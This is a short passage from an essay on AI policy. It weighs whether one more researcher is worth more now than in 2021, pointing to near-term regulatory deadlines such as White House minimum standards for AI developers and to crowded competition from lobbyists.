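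If it has begun, one more researcher could be worth more now than in 2021, despite the larger field. Officials and companies now face specific questions with deadlines, such as what the White House's minimum standards for AI developers should require by the end of January 2027. A useful answer could affect a rule within weeks. But many more people, including the companies' lobbyists, now compete to give that answer, and an official who ignores one researcher can easily find another who says much the same.
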